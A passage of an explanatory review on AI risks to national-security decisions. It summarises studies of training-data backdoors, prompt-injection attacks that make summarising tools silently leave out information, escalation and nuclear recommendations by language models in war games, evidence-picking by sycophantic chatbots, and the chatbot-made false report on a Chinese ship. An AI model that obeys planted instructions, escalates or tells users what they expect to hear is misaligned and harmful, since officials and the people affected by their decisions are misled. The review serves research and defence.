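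This supports one part of the sleeper-agent scenario but leaves others open. Users would notice at once if a briefing tool produced gibberish, though it might still be a nuisance in a crisis. A foreign intelligence service would rather have a tool that left one brigade out of its summaries, and nobody knows whether 250 documents could teach a model something that subtle. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in initial training survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a separate test of a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by commercial standards.

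An adversary wouldn't need access to a ministry's computers, but would have to get the poisoned documents into a developer's training set without knowing which pages the developer will collect or filter out. Moving a model to a classified network doesn't remove the danger, because a commercial model has already learned from the public web by then. It does make the trigger phrase harder to deliver, since the phrase has to appear in something the tool reads. An attacker could choose a phrase that analysts type anyway, such as the name of a town, but testers would then be more likely to come across it. A human reviewer would certainly notice if the tool's output was gibberish, but might not notice that it had left out a brigade.

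### False material that a tool looks up

The forged freight record in the council's archive would not have to influence a model through training, so the figure of 250 documents can't be used to estimate how many forgeries it takes to mislead a tool that searches an archive.

Prompt injection tests don't provide that number either, because they measure whether a model follows planted instructions, and the freight record contains none. A tool could pass every injection test and still mislead the council by repeating the record's claim.

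The closest experiment is in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which describes attacks on models that turn technical documents into compliance records, a task similar to summarising reports. The planted text did contain instructions. On average, the attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Two other small open-weight models were nearly as vulnerable as Qwen.

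Even for Claude Sonnet 5, success rates varied widely by kind of attack. Four kinds, including one called suppression, succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time, so some other kind must have succeeded far more often to bring the average above 10%. The documents were synthetic, and nobody scored whether the models' output was correct when there was no attack. The results are therefore useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a ministry's tool would be wrong.

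### Hidden instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that produced the largest body of evidence on prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. The overall success rate was about 3%, and rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

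In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the model do something harmful without any sign of it in the reply to the user. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. Text planted in a marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the emails were embassy cables, this would closely resemble the scenario in which hidden text on a captured laptop causes an intelligence report to omit a brigade.

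The 0.5% success rate is an average, and the risk for a particular task can be higher or lower. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final count. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, only about seven scenarios would have had no successful attacks, but 24 had none. Participants spread their efforts unevenly, which explains some of the difference, but the model was probably quite safe in some tasks and much weaker in others. A ministry therefore needs to know how vulnerable the model is in the ministry's own task.

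*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes the same point with models that attack other models. Overall, 11.4% of 945 attacks succeeded. In a task about protecting a secret, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 38 of 60 trials and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12. In a task about whether to accept a paper, no attacks succeeded against Claude, but they succeeded against Gemini in 47 of 60 trials. A buyer who chose a model based on only one of these tasks would get the more vulnerable model for the other.

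An attack can also do damage without taking control of the model. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that attackers compromised between 15% and 20% of runs on average, depending on whether a fixed set of checks or another language model judged the outcome. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in under 9% of runs, but its score on the user's task fell from 75.0 to 52.6 when the material contained an attack. That drop might be enough for an adversary who only wants to delay the morning brief or make it less thorough.

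Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single exchange, because participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. That description is reasonable given the participants' access, but they typed their attacks by hand, and later automated attackers have been more persistent.

### Stronger attackers

Models soon got much better at resisting known attacks. In a set of 2,679 attacks saved from the competition, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, saved attacks worked less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

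Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker. They wrote 100 scenarios in which planted text is meant to make a model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the model also logs health readings. Sixteen cooperating AI agents had up to 320 tries at each scenario and could revise their text after every failure.

| Model under attack | Scenarios with no success in 150 tries | Scenarios with no success in up to 320 tries |
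|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

These figures are for the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon itself. When the agents ran on any of three older Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 150 tries in each of the 100 scenarios. A tool can therefore get a perfect score in a security test simply because the tester used a weak attacker. An unchanged tool that passed in January might fail the same test in June because attackers have better models by then.

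The planted requests were deliberately harmless, to separate a model's ability to ignore strangers' instructions from its knowledge that certain actions are dangerous. A model that would log a false blood pressure reading might still refuse to delete a file, so the results may not apply to requests that look dangerous. This limitation matters less for a summarising tool, because leaving a paragraph out of a summary also looks harmless.

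### What defences achieve

Developers can train the model to resist attacks, filter out suspicious text before the model reads it, or limit what the tool can do if an attack succeeds. Kurakin and colleagues report that in late 2025, attackers who could adapt got past twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, though those defences had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks.

In their main test, Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, and their attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios. In a smaller test, they left those defences on and attacked the same model in 80 scenarios from an older benchmark. With 25 tries at each, they succeeded in only six. The outer defences probably explain part of the difference, but the smaller test also used a different attacking model and different scenarios, and allowed far fewer tries.

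Filters also raise false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests models as detectors of hidden instructions in web pages, and Claude Opus 4.5's successor Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged about 4% to 5% of the clean pages. Suppose an archive takes in 10,000 documents a day, of which ten contain an attack. A detector that flags 4% of clean documents would produce about 400 false alarms. Even if it caught all ten attacks, only about one flag in 41 would be genuine, and the person checking the flags would soon expect every one to be false. (The numbers for the archive are invented, and the error rate on cables may differ from the rate on web pages.)

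Limiting what a tool can do is the most dependable safeguard for agents, since an agent without permission to send email can't leak anything by email. It helps much less with a tool that only writes summaries, because the text itself causes the harm. Requiring such a tool to list every document it retrieved next to the summary, including those it left out, would help more.

An adversary could get an instruction to a tool only through material the tool reads. Anyone can plant text for a tool that reads foreign news, but reaching one that reads only embassy cables takes a spy or a careless insider. The lack of feedback is a bigger obstacle. The agents in Google's test saw the result of every attempt, but a foreign intelligence service can't watch 150 attempts fail on a classified tool and revise its text accordingly.

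An attacker could practise on the public version of the same model, since GenAI.mil uses commercial models. Of the attacks saved from the competition, 44 had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. The set is small, and a rehearsed attack may fail against a deployed tool, which has its own instructions and filters. Still, secrecy about the tool protects it less if the public can buy access to the underlying model.

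Human review helps only if the reviewer sees more than the summary, because a well-concealed attack leaves nothing odd in it. Even a reviewer who opens the original document may miss the attacker's text if it is in white type.

Tests are slowly moving closer to real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on commercial agents in their deployed form, including the surrounding software. No equivalent public contest exists for tools on classified networks, and it probably would not be possible to hold one.

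### Models as leaders in a crisis

A decision-support tool can give dangerous advice even when no one attacks it. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which copies of a single language model played eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear strike. The study tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination.

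No model reduced tensions by a statistically significant amount over the course of a simulation. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes were rare, at about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never ordered any. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm ordered them in about 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, and all five models are long out of date.

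Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the experiment with one small model. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48%. In a separate run, having the model write down ideas for de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

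Elbaum and Panter's result shows that careful users can easily make a model escalate less. But if fewer than 50 added words can more than halve escalation, a different 50 could presumably increase it, and the deputy adviser who wants troops at the border would choose the words. The study also did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their goals, so a model could have scored well by conceding everything.

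*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used much newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose choice it had changed.

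| Most severe level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages are imprecise because each model played only 14 sides, counting both sides of a game against itself. GPT-5.2's 14% is two cases. In both, the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear choice into all-out war, whereas Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in its one case.

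The escalation ladder included eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in 21 games. When a model backed down, it used less force but conceded nothing. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 reached battlefield nuclear use on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight it played with one. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look like the cautious model. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular storylines, so other parts of those storylines may have contributed.

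The design of the games also shaped the models' behaviour. Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them risk-tolerant and unpredictable, and every game had a winner. When Gemini described its style as "intuitive with bravado", it was partly repeating its briefing. An official using a model as an adviser would not normally tell it to act like a reckless leader.

### How much the question matters

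Two studies from August 2026 tested the models as advisers. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had experts write 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers are from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, the maker of the Donovan chatbot. Eight models recommended a course of action for a real country from a short list of options. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

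In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended a strike in less than 2% of answers.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move in a board game. One side has nuclear weapons, the other can't retaliate, and launching guarantees a win. Five of the nine launched in nearly every condition, even when they were already winning.

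GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these recent studies, with very different results:

| Study | Task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis over many turns | 64% of sides played |
| Touchent | Advise one side on the last move of a game | 93–100% of runs |

Some of the difference comes from the length of the games. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, and even a 2% chance of nuclear use per turn would lead to nuclear use in about 27% of games of that length. The rest presumably comes from the tasks. Touchent's game makes launching the winning move and never mentions deaths, so a model that launches may just be playing well. None of these three numbers is a general rate at which GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear weapons, and a scenario writer could choose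 among them to make the risk look high or low.

Smaller changes to the prompt also affect the models' advice. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear threats or strikes an average of 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. They don't call this bias, because the two states have different doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by at most about 8 percentage points.

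Touchent found much larger effects. In a version of the game where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate from 40% to 93%. When it was told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the large differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Since a harmless-looking instruction about language can change the advice this much, staff who write a tool's standing instructions should test every sentence of them.

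The same question can also get different answers. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, all five runs agreed on only 43% of prompts. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so the deputy adviser's habit of asking again could work here too. A ministry could probably get steadier answers by fixing the order of the options, which changed between runs, and lowering the randomness setting, which was fairly high. Those answers would not necessarily be safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

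### From the simulated crisis to the real adviser

A model can give reckless advice without an adversary having access to anything, but the systems tested in the laboratory differ from those deployed. These studies tested general-purpose models, in most cases through a developer's ordinary interface. A tool on a classified network has its own instructions, documents and software. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a tool may behave differently from the model inside it and needs separate testing. The results of that testing would probably be secret.

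The benchmark's format was also narrow. It did not offer calling an ally, sending a private message or waiting for better intelligence, any of which a good human adviser might suggest. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19% of crisis answers and 39% of the others. Most of the alternatives they proposed were close to a listed option with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

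The models in Rivera's and Payne's games also carried out their own decisions, with no general or minister to overrule them. In a ministry, an official would have to act on a model's recommendation for it to take effect, and experiments with people are needed to measure how readily they accept such advice.

Jensen and colleagues also had no experts answer their 151 scenarios, so the models' answers can't be compared with human ones. They want future researchers to collect expert answers. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than their models were, but without expert answers to the 151 scenarios, nobody can say whether a model that recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises is more dangerous than the officials it would advise.

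## Experiments with people who use AI advice

Experimenters measure how readily people accept AI advice by giving them a task with a known answer, along with advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. Most participants have been students or paid volunteers recruited online, and their tasks were simpler than the ones analysts do.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

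*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a national security task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

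Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, those with the least background in AI changed about 20% of their answers, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

That reading goes a little beyond the data, because a changed answer isn't necessarily an error. Some of the advice was right, and participants who had misidentified the aircraft did well to take it. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

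*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares errors on the same task by 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

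In 2023 Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the people who do this work in the armed forces. The cadets' results cast doubt on that, but three other factors could each explain part of the gap between cadets and civilians. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

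### Rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures may not show that distrust is the bigger problem, because the comparison seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Someone who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 702 civilians played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 rounds, and the comparison covers 1,592.

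*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a study from the Wharton School, provides better evidence that people reject or ignore sound advice. Participants worked on puzzles and could choose to consult a chatbot. When the chatbot had the right answer, they still got 29% of the puzzles wrong, mostly because they often didn't ask it. Those who did ask rejected the right answer about 7% of the time.

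In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the reasoning. Their experiments used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

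The first of three experiments had 359 participants, of whom 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short, confident explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When it was wrong, those who had consulted it gave its answer about 80% of the time.

That 80% is easy to misread. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that many people would have given anyway, and those who asked for help were probably less sure of themselves. The effect on accuracy is a better measure:

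| Group | No AI available | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People consulted it on 53% of the puzzles. If it affected only those puzzles, it lowered accuracy on them by about 27 points, which is a large effect but well short of 80%.

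Correct chatbot advice raised people's accuracy by 25 points. On these figures, access to the chatbot improves average accuracy if it is right more than about 36% of the time. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and a security council that might send troops to a border because of one false claim needs a far more reliable tool.

Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

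Nobody told the participants which of the AI's answers were faulty, and their confidence suggests that most of them didn't notice the errors. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* cites this work as a warning to the Pentagon, but the experiments don't show, as it claims, that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. If users don't notice the errors, they need a way to detect them rather than a reason to stop passing on answers they know are false.

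The theory behind the experiments also goes further than the results. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), the researchers believe AI is now a third system of thought, as influential as intuition and deliberation. Seven puzzles can show that people copy wrong answers from AI, but older ideas such as automation bias would also predict this.

### Explanations that sound expert

The Wharton chatbot gave a short explanation for each answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied how an adversary could exploit such explanations by leaving the tool's wrong answer unchanged and making the explanation for it more convincing. Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

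Participants relied mainly on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their trust averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Participants could usually tell right answers from wrong ones when they knew something about the subject, but not when they judged by the explanation.

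Wrong answers were also more convincing on harder questions. Among the styles that Fan and colleagues tested, answers that gave citations and statistics in a neutral tone tended to be trusted most, while flattery and emotional language usually did worse than neutral wording. This is a concern for intelligence work, where good reports are expected to have a neutral tone and cite their sources. The exact ranking of styles is less certain, because each of the 126 combinations of style had an average of only about 49 ratings of wrong answers. Some of those near the top probably ranked there by luck.

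The study measured trust rather than decisions. An average of 4.5 is slightly above the middle of the scale, and many people who gave that score might have checked the answer before acting on it. The main comparison is between wrong and right answers with the same kind of explanation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion. To measure how much a persuasive explanation adds, the main comparison would have to be between persuasive and plain explanations of the same wrong answers.

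### Examples that always fit

A tool can also mislead without stating anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths of Princeton University analyse a chatbot that picks its evidence to suit the user's guess. Call the first piece of evidence $d_0$, a possible explanation $h$, and the chatbot's next example $d_1$. If the chatbot draws that example from what one would expect to see if the user's own guess were true, then averaged over many users

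$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\right]=p(h\mid d_0)$$

The users as a group learn nothing, because on average each explanation seems as likely after the new example as before it. But each user sees one fitting example after another and grows more confident in their initial guess. This happens without wishful thinking, even to a perfectly rational user who mistakes the examples for a fair sample.

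Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people online, using a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people first think the numbers go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess. After the first and second rounds, they received another set of numbers that obeyed the true rule.

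When the new sets were random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when an ordinary chatbot chose the sets. Confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale in the random group and rose by 5 in the chatbot group. The random group had the most people who never gave a final rating, which may have distorted the confidence comparison.

The harm seems to have come from the chatbot's choice of examples rather than from praise, although press accounts describe this as a study of flattery. In a group whose chatbot was told to praise the user enthusiastically, 11.8% of participants found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. An honest analyst who mentions a hunch to the tool could therefore get a selection of evidence as one-sided as the deputy adviser's, without wanting it. However, the puzzle was a five-minute task with nothing at stake, and an analyst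 can usually search the archive independently.

### What senior officials asked for

These participants mostly accepted what the AI gave them. British officials were more cautious in a study by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier research and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a table-top exercise on election security for 16 senior officials, using invented outputs from a plausible classification tool.

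The 16 officials examined the AI-based findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All were uneasy about models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources that a person could follow. A minority asked for technical details, such as the tool's past performance, training data, and evaluation by its makers. The officials trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have used its findings to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action.

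If officials always behaved like this, many of the scenarios would fail at the last step. But the officials knew that the findings came from AI and that researchers were watching, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that being observed may have changed their behaviour. The study also had no comparison group that received the same findings without a mention of AI.

Officials may learn less from the label in real use. Participants in the wider study generally agreed that most finished reports need only state that AI played a part, since the analyst has already allowed for the tool's errors. One interviewee thought a report had "gone wrong" if readers needed any skill to interpret it. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce a tool's technical results to two measures, its accuracy and its past consistency, and then combine these into a single confidence rating. That rating would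 inform the standard terms British analysts already use for likelihood and confidence.

A minister can use a single rating, but it can hide a weakness that matters for the decision at hand. Suppose a translation tool gets 95% of messages right overall but only 60% right in one border dialect. A rating based on the overall figure would mislead a council discussing the border. Hughes and colleagues partly address this by recommending that officials be able to request more detail, and that experts offer a short briefing before important decisions that rely on AI. The briefing seems more useful, because an official who has never heard of the dialect problem won't know to ask about it.

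They also recommend a guide to describing AI-related uncertainty in standard terms, training for analysts and decision-makers, and a formal accreditation programme for the tools. The exercise didn't test whether any of these reduces errors, but later experiments give some indication of how well training and other safeguards work.

### Keeping a human in the loop

The usual safeguard is to have a person approve the tool's output. In every experiment described so far, participants were free to reject the advice but still accepted some that was wrong. How well this safeguard works depends on whether conditions help the person catch mistakes.

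In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 participants, time pressure made people less accurate at solving puzzles but not noticeably more deferential to AI. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy without AI from 47% to 33%. Among people who consulted a faulty chatbot, 72% followed it under time pressure and 75% did so without it. This result doesn't support the many scenarios that assume haste increases deference, or Rosen and Anderson-Samways's expectation that automation bias would be worst in a hurry, though haste may affect targeting officers differently from people solving puzzles.

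Under the time limit, people who regularly used the chatbot got 71% of the puzzles right when its answer was right, more than twice the rate without the chatbot, and 12% when its answer was wrong. Taking the tool away from a rushed analyst could therefore make the analyst less accurate.

Pay and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the faulty answers they saw, compared with 20% in the ordinary group, and followed correct answers slightly more often. But they still accepted most of the faulty answers, and their accuracy was about 19 points lower with a faulty chatbot than without one, compared with about 12 points lower in the ordinary group. The drop was larger because they had become much better at solving the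 puzzles alone, so copying faulty answers reduced their accuracy more.

The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them worked. An intelligence agency would struggle to provide similar feedback, because an analyst may not learn for years, if ever, whether a neighbouring country was arming a militia. The test with known forgeries suggested for the council could also serve as training with quick feedback, but only on the kinds of forgery the trainers had thought of.

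The aircraft experiments indirectly tested the effect of warnings. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. They report that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often on the advice of the supposedly well-tested advisers, while the label made almost no difference to the civilians. The paper's text and tables give different figures for how often people changed their answers overall, so the ratio is more informative than the rates. Paying attention to such labels is sensible if they are accurate, but in the experiment they were unrelated to whether the advice was right, and the cadets could not have known that. A supplier's unsupported claim of thorough testing could presumably sway a careful officer in the same way.

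Another common proposal is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, so there was no comparison group. The cadets followed wrong advice far less often than the Wharton participants, who could consult the chatbot before thinking at all, but the tasks were too different to show that answering first helps. The rule is also harder to apply to a summary than to a photograph. An analyst can't form an opinion about 300 cables without reading some of them, and the tool is meant to save that reading. Reading a small random sample first might be a workable compromise.

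Training is the remedy that officials propose most often, and the cadets are the best evidence for it here. West Point teaches all of them about AI and about making decisions in war. But cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they may have been more careful before they arrived. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove training made the difference. The 2023 survey is also a reason for caution about very short courses, since people with a modest background in AI changed their answers most often. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was working to preserve users' judgement, or even monitoring how the tools affected them.

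### From volunteers to trained analysts

Trained analysts should do better than these volunteers in some ways. They know their subject, and participants in Fan and colleagues' study were much better at spotting wrong answers when they relied on their own knowledge. Analysts can also usually open the original document, ask a colleague and take longer than 30 seconds, and mistakes can hurt their careers. The cadets, who had not yet served as officers, made roughly half as many errors of this kind as the civilians.

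Other differences suggest the opposite. Agencies buy these tools largely for work that analysts can't do unaided, such as reading a language they don't know or searching millions of messages, and analysts' own knowledge helps least with such work. The experimental tools were also wrong far more often than a tool in service should be, about half the time at Wharton and three-quarters of the time in Fan and colleagues' study. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. People may therefore check a tool less carefully after months of correct answers than after a recent error.

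For these reasons, none of the percentages can replace the invented error rates in the council example. Even the cadets' 8.3% comes from a task where the picture contained everything needed to catch the mistake, whereas the council's analyst would face a forged freight record that looks genuine.

The experiments also provide little evidence about omissions, such as a summary that leaves out an enemy brigade. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could detect only cases in which people followed bad advice, not cases in which they failed to act because the system had not prompted them. The Wharton chatbot and the explanations in Fan and colleagues' study likewise gave wrong answers that a careful reader could question. The Princeton puzzle comes closest to testing an omission, because every set of numbers the chatbot offered was valid and the problem was the sets it didn't show.

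## Incidents in military and intelligence use

Two incidents from the same war can be compared with the scenarios, though the public record of each has large gaps. In spring 2026, according to CNN, an American military analyst accepted a wrong answer from a chatbot, and US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship as a result. Volunteers in experiments know that their errors will have no such consequences. Earlier in the war, a missile had hit an Iranian school, and many critics blamed AI before much was known about the cause.

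### The report on the Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. An intelligence report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran had stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong. The account relies on four unnamed people, and every later version retells it. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints long extracts from the CNN article, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) has the fullest retelling of what the analyst did. Together they allow a fairly detailed reconstruction:

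1. An analyst in the special operations forces had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. It came from Special Operations Command Pacific, which has its headquarters in Hawaii.
2. The analyst put this material to a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) from government databases.
3. The chatbot identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components, and the analyst didn't notice the mistake.
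4. The analyst used AI a second time, to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
5. Commanders took the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They learned that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and they called the operation off.

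The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

Scenario writers had mostly missed the fourth step. In their published stories, a tool produces a bad output and a hurried person accepts it. Here the analyst also used a tool to make the output look like finished intelligence. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look conventional. Before language models, a report in the proper format was weak evidence that a trained person had spent time on it, and anyone writing it by hand had to go back over the claims one by one. A chatbot can produce the format in seconds, so the format is no longer evidence of that work.

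The commanders apparently didn't know that AI had played a part until someone looked into it. If the report had carried a label disclosing the use of AI, they might have scrutinized it more closely from the start, as senior British officials did in the study by Hughes and colleagues. But the analyst had not allowed for the tool's errors, which counts against the view, common in that study, that a finished report needs only such a label.

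None of the accounts mentions a reviewer between the analyst and the report's recipients. Either there was none, as in the version of the security council example without a reviewer, or the reviewer also missed the error.

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government. A chatbot on the public internet can't search classified databases, so if CNN's sources described the process correctly, either the tool ran on a government network or the analyst copied secret material into it. Ynet reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so the distinction between the two may matter less than it seems.

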